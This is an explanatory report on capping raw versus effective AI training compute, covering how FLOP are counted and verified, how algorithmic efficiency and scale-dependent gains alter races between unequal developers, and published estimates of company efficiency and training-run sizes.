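# Caps on raw training compute and caps on effective compute when AI developers differ in algorithmic efficiency

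## Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the two kinds of cap

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training repeatedly adjusts as the model processes text, images or other data. Bigger models and more data both require more operations, and both have tended to produce more capable models, so lawmakers in the United States and Europe have used training compute as a rough early sign of how powerful a model will be. Several groups of researchers and campaigners have gone further and proposed a cap, a fixed number of operations that no developer may exceed.

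A cap on raw training compute limits every developer to the same number of operations, but some developers get more from each operation than others. A developer with better training methods might match its rival's model with half the operations, and if both must stop at the same count, it ends up with the better model. A cap on effective compute adjusts the count for efficiency, so the more efficient developer has to stop after fewer operations. The choice between these caps affects who wins a race between unequal developers and how much each of them spends on it.

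### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP counts the total operations performed, whereas FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or data centre.

A training run's total compute can be calculated in two ways. The first is to multiply a chip's speed by its running time and the number of chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI processor, which at 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The second is to work out the number of operations from the model's architecture and the amount of training data, both of which the developer settles before training starts. Developers do this calculation anyway because their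 costs depend on it. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips in 2024 cost about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP.

There is less agreement on which operations to count. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of data, then refine it in post-training, which teaches it such things as following instructions and solving problems. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning, which they describe as the main part of post-training, usually took about 1% as many operations and, with one odd exception, no more than about 14%. The EU's AI Act refers to a cumulative total, which points toward counting both stages. Those percentages date from 2024, and at least one later proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would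 set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Raw compute, the quantity used below, is the number of operations the developer performs in training, with no adjustment for how well it uses them.

The reasons for capping operations rather than capability, which is what people fear, are mostly practical. A developer can count operations in advance, but learns what a model can do only after training it. By then it may be too late to contain a dangerous model, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's governance team wants to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can do it safely.

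Outsiders can also check the count of operations without seeing the developer's code or data, because the operations need chips that few firms can make. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could locate the chips, have each data centre keep a register of what its chips have been doing, and re-run some of the declared jobs to test the register. The data centre would then have to show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

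Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose building the limit into the hardware. A tamper-proof processor beside each chip would keep a running total of compute and halt the work at the limit. Nobody has that hardware yet. Even with it, a developer might evade a per-device limit by splitting one large training run into many small ones.

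Large training runs are easier to police than small ones. By MIRI's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days, and 100,000 would need nearly four months to perform 10²⁷ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, mainly by satellite, if nobody is hiding them, but that detection gets much harder below that size. A low cap is therefore harder to enforce than a high one. Better algorithms make enforcement harder still, because they let a small hidden site do what once took a large one.

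### Caps and reporting thresholds

The best-known laws on training compute impose duties on developers who exceed a threshold, but allow them to continue training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A US executive order of 2023, no longer in force, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection. They think compute is too crude a measure of risk to be the only basis for deciding which safeguards a developer must ultimately adopt.

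A reporting threshold requires a developer to do some paperwork, while a cap makes training runs above it illegal. Licensing falls between the two, since a developer needs permission and may not get it. The distinction matters here because a cap, unlike a reporting threshold, can take away part of a leading developer's lead.

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements, or for ways to verify them, and found four that specify limits in FLOP. Their table separates strict thresholds, above which training is forbidden, from regulated ones, which bring licensing or monitoring. The lowest strict limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, proposed by Scher and colleagues, who would also require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. The table lists a strict limit of 10²⁵ for Al Ramiah and colleagues, but this is questionable because they mention that number as an example of an initial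 ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny, which is closer to a reporting threshold than to a ban. The highest strict limit is 10²⁷, proposed in both Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, with licensing from 10²⁵.

Older proposals cover a similar range. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed a global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the figure in Miotti's later plan. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge with an outright ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

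Limits at the top and bottom of this range amount to different policies. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and was already somewhat behind the frontier when Scher and colleagues wrote. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many considerably fewer. A limit of 10²⁷ would have allowed all of those models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, took the statement as bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because if frontier models need so little, developers outside the monitored group may soon have enough.

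### Efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets from each operation, measured against a stated reference method. A developer that reaches a result with half the operations the reference method would need has an efficiency of 2. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which gives the number of operations the reference method would need for the same result. A run that uses 30 units of raw compute at an efficiency of 2 therefore counts as 60 units of effective compute.

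In a race between two developers, the ratio of their efficiencies is what matters. Here A is the more efficient developer, B is the less efficient one, and *k* is A's efficiency divided by B's. The arithmetic is simplest when effective compute is measured relative to B's methods. B's effective compute then equals its raw compute, and A's effective compute is *k* times its raw compute.

A FLOP cap, *C*, limits the number of operations each developer may perform. B can therefore reach an effective compute of *C*, while A, which is *k* times as efficient, can reach *kC*. An effective-compute cap, *M*, limits the product of operations and efficiency, so B may perform *M* operations and A only *M*/*k*. These limits would stay the same if a regulator measured efficiency relative to A's methods instead of B's and changed the cap from *M* to *M*/*k*.

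An effective-compute cap serves the purpose of a limit better than a raw-compute cap, since two runs with the same effective compute should yield about equally capable models, whoever trains them. Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommended that regulators not use effective compute for now, because it is much harder to determine than a count of operations and outsiders may need a developer's secrets to verify it.

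In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text before any later training. Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), includes the company's own loss curve and discusses the measure's merits and drawbacks. More operations and better algorithms both lower the loss, so a limit on loss behaves much like a cap on effective compute.

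Scher and colleagues would keep a FLOP cap and also ban research into better training algorithms. MIRI expects the monitors to let supervised runs use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If that worked, *k* would stay roughly where it was when the agreement took effect. A would keep its head start unless it had to share its methods.

### The race as a contest

How a cap affects a race depends on why the developers are spending. A developer pays for chips, electricity and staff before it knows whether its model will beat a rival's. If the model loses, the developer gets none of that money back, whereas losing bidders in an ordinary auction keep theirs.

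Economists have two standard models for this kind of competition. The first is the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins the prize and every bidder pays their own bid. For AI developers, the bid is effective compute and the payment is the cost of the operations used to reach it, so A pays less than B for the same bid. A developer that falls just short of the highest bid wins nothing.

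In the second model, the lottery contest, more effort raises a developer's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Each unit of effective compute is like one ticket in a draw, so the developer with fewer tickets still wins some of the time.

The all-pay auction describes the market better when customers can easily tell which AI model is best and switch to it at once, and the lottery does when luck in research, timing or salesmanship matters a good deal. Both leave out a lot. For example, a runner-up still sells its model to some customers, and first place may be worth more to one company than to another.

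Suppose developer A gets twice as much from each operation as developer B, so *k* = 2. The prize is worth 100 to each, and one unit of operations costs 1. With no cap, neither has any reason to spend more than 100, which would buy B 100 units of effective compute and A 200.

Under a FLOP cap of 40, developers A and B may each perform 40 units of operations, at a cost of 40 each. This gives B 40 units of effective compute and A 80, because A's algorithms are twice as efficient. Under an effective-compute cap of 40, B's position is unchanged, but A must stop after 20 units of operations, at a cost of 20.

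| Rule | Most operations A may perform | Most effective compute A can reach | Most operations B may perform | Most effective compute B can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP cap, *C* = 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Effective-compute cap, *M* = 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

B can match anything A does under the cap on effective compute, though at twice the price, but it cannot match A's best effort under the cap on raw compute. These figures are only upper limits. Either developer may stop well short of its limit or decide not to enter the race, and a limit on one changes how much it makes sense for the other to spend. The table therefore does not show which cap leaves the contest more equal, either in each developer's chance of winning or in what each can expect to gain from taking part. It also does not show the drawbacks of that equality, which could be more money spent on training or a weaker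 reward for finding better algorithms.

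## What effective compute measures

Calculating effective compute starts with pretraining loss. During pretraining, a language model learns to guess the next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss is its average penalty for wrong or hesitant guesses on text it has not seen. A loss of 4.7 means the model is about as unsure as if it had to pick among 110 equally likely tokens. The 110 is the model's perplexity, and the loss is its natural logarithm, so pretraining loss is also called log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, that later methods mainly harness it, and that developers should compare themselves by it.

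When developers give a training method more compute, its loss falls along a fairly smooth curve towards a floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable. That curve makes it possible to convert a loss into an amount of compute:

1. Train a series of models of different sizes with the reference method, measure their losses on the same held-out text, and fit a curve of loss against compute.
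2. Measure the new model's loss on that text and read off the compute at which the reference curve reaches it. This is the new model's effective compute.
3. Divide by the operations the new model actually used. This is its algorithmic efficiency.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published curves that can serve as an example. They trained small models of two kinds on the same web text. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind today's language models. Writing *x* for the number of operations, they fitted:

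- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × *x*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷
- Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × *x*⁻⁰·⁰⁹³

The 1.9 is the floor. The rest is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

Suppose the LSTM is the reference method and someone trains a Transformer with 10¹⁶ operations. The Transformer's reducible loss is 2.80, and its total loss is 4.70. The LSTM needs about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach the same reducible loss, so the Transformer's effective compute is about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations and its efficiency is about 15. Much of the research literature calls this ratio the "compute-equivalent gain".

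A badly tuned reference method makes every other method look more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM with the settings an earlier paper recommended for dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. It reached a loss of 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. If the LSTM curve holds a little below the range they fitted, that one setting makes roughly an eightfold difference in compute. A regulator stating efficiencies would therefore have to publish the full reference method, including its settings.

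### Small gaps in loss, large gaps in compute

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a large difference in effective compute produces only a small difference in loss. Suppose reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Tripling compute then multiplies reducible loss by 3⁻⁰·⁰⁵, a reduction of about 5%. Total loss falls by an even smaller percentage because the irreducible part stays the same.

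The exponent of −0.05 is an assumption, and steeper curves give bigger gaps. With the exponent of −0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers, tripling the compute cuts reducible loss by about 10%. They also cite a study that used different data and a different tokenizer, whose exponent of −0.154 would make the reduction about 16%.

The flatness matters most when someone calculates effective compute from loss, because even a slight error in the measured loss, deliberate or not, has a large effect on the result. With an exponent of −0.05, a 1% error in the reducible loss becomes an error of about 22% in effective compute. With −0.093, it becomes about 11%. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that it may be unclear what counts as gaming the measure, for instance if a company changes its tokenizer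 (the program that cuts text into tokens) or trains for something other than predicting the next token. They are less worried about comparing companies, since they think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset to test all the leading companies' models.

Yearly changes in loss can be small, as OpenAI's published figures show. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line to the losses of the company's models on text from its own codebase in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Converting these declines into effective compute would also require a reference curve measured on the same text.

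The choice of reference method affects the size of the gap in effective compute between two models but not which is ahead, because the model with the lower loss has more effective compute either way. Two models whose effective compute differs threefold on the Transformer curve above differ about 4.6-fold on the LSTM curve, which is flatter, so closing the same gap in loss takes more extra compute. A claim that one developer is "three times as efficient" as another therefore means little unless it names the reference method.

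### Advantages that grow with scale

The worked examples in the previous section assumed that a developer's efficiency is the same whatever the size of its training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption and found it false for some of the most important improvements in language models.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms had made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, later researchers began with ablation experiments, in which they undid modern improvements in a small Transformer. They varied the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the method for representing word order, and several other components, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes increased the compute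 needed by less than a factor of 2.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for switching from LSTM to Transformer, gives a combined improvement of 21.7 times, but the measured improvement was 7.9 times. A regulator could not work out a developer's efficiency by multiplying the published gain for each of its techniques, so someone would have to test them all together.

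That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the researchers next trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage grew as the models improved, from 7.9-fold at a total loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, and by extrapolation to about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. This improvement is scale-dependent, meaning its benefit grows with the size of the training run. By contrast, a Transformer with several components reverted to older versions had almost the same slope as the modern one (exponents of −0.089 and −0.093), which suggests that the newer versions help by about the same factor at any size.

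The other scale-dependent change Gundlach and colleagues identified was in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training data. An influential 2020 recipe put most of any extra compute into model size, while the 2022 "Chinchilla" recipe increases both equally. Using published formulas rather than training new models, they calculated that switching recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. At that scale they estimate a total gain since the LSTM of 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total could be as little as 20-fold.

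The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The estimate for 2023 extrapolates curves from very small models across several orders of magnitude, and it is sensitive to their slopes. Changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, compared with the original 3,360, even when the curves are fixed to match the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Better tuning of large LSTMs, which few people have had reason to attempt, might also narrow the gap.

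Scale-dependence may be one reason why estimates of the Transformer's efficiency gain disagree. Ho and colleagues inferred a 7.2-fold gain, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7, from the published results of many models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compared the compute figures in the original Transformer paper with those of rival translation systems and found a gain of 20-fold to 50-fold. The two estimates may both be correct, but for different scales.

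### One pair of developers, several efficiency ratios

If A's advantage over B comes from a scale-dependent improvement, the efficiency ratio *k* rises with the size of the run. On the two fitted curves, the Transformer is 15 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 37 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. If the curves continued unchanged, this ratio would grow 15-fold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, the lowest and highest strict limits in current proposals.

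No two leading developers' algorithms differ as much as an LSTM and a Transformer do, so *k* should change much less for them. The modern and older-style Transformers are perhaps a closer comparison. Even their tiny difference in slope, taken at face value, would raise *k* by about a third between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷.

The mixture-of-experts design is a likelier source of a large change. It splits a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that it doubles efficiency at every scale, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. The two estimates differ considerably, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If so, a developer that had mastered the design would have a larger lead over one that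 had not under a high FLOP cap than under a low one.

Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 2 when A performs 10²⁴ operations and rises steadily to 4 at 10²⁷. A can then reach twice B's effective compute under a FLOP cap of 10²⁴, and four times B's under a cap of 10²⁷. Each cap applies equally to both developers, but the stricter one keeps their effective compute closer together.

Under an effective-compute cap of 10²⁷, A may perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. This allowance is 10²⁷ divided by about 3.5, which is A's efficiency advantage in a run of that size. The advantage is 4 in full-sized runs, so a regulator who divided by 4 would hold A slightly below the intended limit.

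Efficiency advantages can also shrink with scale. Forethought mentions a study that found filtering out low-quality training data helps small runs, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If developer A's lead came from better filtering, a higher cap would reduce it.

Sanderson and colleagues call an algorithmic advance compute-independent if it brings a similar gain at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts performance at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. Their compute-independent examples include layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. They class the Transformer and mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent.

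The researchers tested both kinds of advance on two sizes of nanoGPT, a small language model. The compute-independent advances together gave gains of up to 3.5-fold, while the compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger. Because the experiments never reached a scale at which the compute-dependent techniques helped, the case for classifying them that way rests largely on published results from bigger models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar classification, based partly on which algorithms appeared only in the largest models. That is weak evidence, since a developer might use a technique only in large models for other reasons, such as saving memory.

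FlashAttention, one of Gundlach and colleagues' compute-independent examples, arranges a Transformer's calculations so that chips finish them sooner. They note that it saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. A developer that uses it can train more cheaply but cannot train a better model under a FLOP cap, so FlashAttention does not raise algorithmic efficiency as defined here, which counts operations rather than time or energy.

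Much of the data for estimating *k* would have to come from the companies, so it matters how they measure their own progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates two methods with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026, using newer algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵. In the first method, the company calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, and reports an efficiency gain of about 3×. In the second, it uses the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, finds that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, and reports a gain of 2.5×.

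The first method gives a higher figure because it includes the extra benefit that new algorithms get from a bigger training run. Davidson guesses that companies use this method but repeat the measurement every few months, so compute grows little between measurements and the exaggeration is small. Outsiders cannot check this until companies publish the data, which Davidson asks them to do.

Even if Davidson is right, the companies' figures describe efficiency at their current training scale. That may be good enough for a cap near the frontier. For a cap far below the frontier, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the second method is the better model. Each developer would run its current algorithms at the level of the cap, and the regulator would compare the results.

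### What each count leaves out

The discussion so far covers a single pretraining run that starts from scratch. Developers can now also improve a model in several other ways, which count differently toward raw and effective compute.

| Source of improvement | Raw compute | Effective compute, from pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a stronger model's outputs | Includes the new model's own training, but usually not the stronger model's | Includes the benefit if it lowers pretraining loss |
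| Building on an existing model | Includes the earlier training only if the rule adds it up | Includes the earlier training |
| Synthetic data | Includes training on the data; rules differ on generating it | Includes the benefit only as far as it lowers loss on the test text |
| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | Includes it if the rule covers post-training | Leaves it out |
| Extra compute at the time of use | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

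In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A full count would include training the teacher and generating the outputs the student imitates, but current policies typically count only the student's run. If a FLOP cap also counted only the student's run, a developer could use its whole allowance on a teacher and then use it again on a student.

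Effective compute closes that gap if the student's loss reflects what it has learned, but distillation also distorts the efficiency figure. A student that fully matched its teacher with 3% of the compute would appear 33 times as efficient, though its developer might have no better algorithms than anyone else. Part of *k* then reflects access to a strong teacher. If B can train on the outputs of A's public model, B's measured efficiency may rise sharply even if B does no research of its own.

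Building on an existing model raises a similar accounting problem. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning to a model it already had, and Epoch AI estimates that this took a fifth as much compute as the original pretraining. Counting only the new work would therefore capture just a sixth of the total. OpenAI's o1 probably started from GPT-4o and, by Epoch AI's best guess, needed less than a tenth as much compute again, so counting only the new work would understate the total more than tenfold. Anyone who downloads an openly released model can also avoid repeating its pretraining. A sound FLOP cap would count all the compute used to train a model, including compute used by earlier developers.

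Synthetic data is training material written by other AI models. Epoch AI reports that the data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was generated by the stronger GPT-4o, and that this took the equivalent of about 25% of phi-4's pretraining budget. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate such data, but the 2023 US executive order did not. It is also getting harder to decide which compute to count. For example, the developers of Kimi K2 used models to generate whole training environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes.

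The effect of such data on effective compute depends on the test text. A model trained on thousands of worked mathematics problems may be much better at mathematics but hardly better at predicting ordinary web pages. Larsen and colleagues also raise the possibility that some training data could worsen a model's measured loss in a way that testers would find hard to undo. The model's measured effective compute would then be lower than its abilities warrant.

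The largest gap is in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss, so the method described above gives them about the same effective compute. But Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

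The same thing seems to happen across many models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares the scores of reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose about 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did overall (range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

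A FLOP count can include reinforcement learning, but it counts each of those operations the same as a pretraining operation. Epoch AI estimates that the modest extra compute in o1 raised its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77%, and that the same compute spent on more pretraining would hardly have changed the score. The usual counts also omit reward models, separate models that grade the main model's attempts and can take a lot of compute to train and run.

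One could fix effective compute by measuring what the finished model can do instead of its loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite one such estimate, by Ho and Berg, that the shift from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But benchmark scores have a ceiling. o1 scored 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems where GPT-4o scored 50%, which leaves too little room on that test to distinguish between later models. The measure would also vary by task, since reinforcement learning helps some abilities much more than others.

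Part of o1's improvement came from working longer on each question, and neither raw nor effective training compute includes the compute this uses. Both measures also leave out the tools around a model, such as the web search and coding environments that companies now build into their products. A developer at its limit under either cap could still improve its product by using more compute on each answer.

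## How much developers differ in efficiency

To calculate the efficiency ratio *k* for two real companies, an outsider would need each company's training compute and its models' results on a common test. Test results are easy to find, but the leading companies mostly keep their compute figures secret. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are not enough to calculate *k*, because each company measured loss on its own data (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The available estimates therefore rely on benchmark scores, outside guesses about compute and occasional disclosures.

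### Separating company from compute

The broadest comparison comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then fitted an equation with four sources of performance:

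log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The company effect captures the "secret sauce", which is whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others trained with the same compute. The remaining variation is specific to the individual model. Dividing a company effect by 0.789 converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. For example, OpenAI's effect is 0.805, so OpenAI gets about as much from one operation as a typical small developer gets from 10.

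| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 |
| Microsoft | 60 |
| 01-AI | 23 |
| xAI | 13 |
| OpenAI | 10 |
| Anthropic | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 |
| Google | 6 |
| Meta | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2 |

The value of *k* for any two companies is the ratio of their figures. It is about 1.2 for OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 2.2 for xAI and Google. These ratios are very uncertain, because OpenAI's figure ranges from 1.4 to 79 within one standard error, and the estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on only the larger half of the major developers' models, 61 in all. Those coefficients imply a *k* of about 1.8 for OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 6.6 for xAI and Google.

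Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same company. After controlling for company, period and compute, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. An estimate of *k* based on a single model per company could easily reflect an unusually good or bad training run.

At the frontier, compute mattered much more than the other factors. The best model at the start of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30% after a correction for guessing, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 85%. By the study's figures, compute grew almost 5,000-fold between them. That growth alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the companies added 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it used compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models.

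The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.AI. If it were ten times too high, the contribution of compute would drop to about 2.1, which is still most of the rise. The researchers repeated the analysis without the 16 models with figures from that site, and compute was again the largest factor, but this excluded the large closed models most relevant here.

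Efficiency matters much more below the frontier. The smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% took 10²³·¹ operations to train at the start of the period and 10²¹·⁴ at the end, a 50-fold reduction. Company advantages and shared progress contributed about equally to this reduction.

The frontier result describes a period in which developers could keep adding compute, so it doesn't show that *k* is too small to matter under a cap. A doubling of efficiency is small compared with a 5,000-fold increase in operations. But when a FLOP cap binds both developers, they use the same amount of compute, and efficiency accounts for the whole difference in their effective compute.

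### Comparing losses on the same text

Magic, a company that builds AI models for coding, compared developers by pretraining loss instead. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic reports training models of increasing size, fitting a curve of loss against compute, and then measuring the losses of four openly released models on the same unseen text. It expressed loss in bits per byte, which removes the effect of different tokenizers. The table shows how many times more operations each of these models took to train than Magic's method would need to reach the same loss.

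| Model | Private code | Recent research papers | Worked maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 45 | 127 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 47 | 35 | 15 |

These values of *k* are very large, but they vary with the test text. On mathematics papers alone, Magic's advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro drops to a factor of 21. Comparisons between its rivals also vary. Nvidia's model and DeepSeek V4 Pro are equally efficient on private code, but Nvidia's is about eight times as efficient on worked maths problems. A regulator would have to choose the test text before it could say which developer was more efficient.

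Magic attributes its lead to dozens of changes in model design, optimiser, training objective and choice of data. It wants to build models for coding and AI research, and gave less priority to subjects such as local news and sport, so a test weighted towards code and research makes its lead look larger than a broader test would. Its rivals have also become more efficient. Magic estimates that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark about 3.3 times.

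### Which runs a cap of 10²⁶ would bind

In December 2026, Anthropic stated that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to backslashN. The statement gave outsiders a rare check on their compute estimates, which Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said had generally been too high. In 2025, Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, who had just published an article on new AI models, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The blogger Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's note.

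When an outsider overestimates a developer's compute, they underestimate its efficiency by the same factor. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on backslashN's post, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If they took fewer than 10²⁶, as Nesov now thinks likely for several of them, his guess made Anthropic look less than a third as efficient as it was. An estimate based on the number of chips can be wrong if it assumes the wrong number format, because chips perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Nesov had assumed 8-bit and now leans towards 16-bit.

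The word "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov reads the statement as consistent with more than 10²⁶ operations for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased ones from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

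Figures for other large runs are mostly guesses. Before Anthropic made its statement, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, used Anthropic's total compute supply to estimate that Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Mythos and Spud, an OpenAI model developed at about the same time, may be the first models large enough to make full use of 10²⁷ operations. This would take about 1.2 trillion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and 120 tokens of training data per active parameter. This estimate is of how much compute the models could use, and OpenAI may have used less.

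| Training run | Operations | Basis | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 4 × 10²⁷ | LifeArchitect.AI's estimate | Yes |
| Mythos (Anthropic) | 10²⁷ | Greenblatt's guess | Yes |
| Spud (OpenAI) | Up to 10²⁷ | Guess from model size | Probably |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3 × 10²⁶ | Nesov's working figure | Yes |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Anthropic | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5–8 × 10²⁴ | Inferred from Magic's comparison | No |
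| Magic's largest run | About 10²⁴ | Magic | No |

On these figures, a cap of 10²⁶ would limit the largest runs at OpenAI and Anthropic but would not affect DeepSeek or Magic. The "no" entries are much more certain than the "yes" entries, because the high figures are outside estimates, and Anthropic says such estimates of its own models have been wrong.

The cap would probably affect more developers over time. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has risen about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If DeepSeek increased its compute at that rate from 7 × 10²⁴ operations, it would reach the cap in about 20 months.

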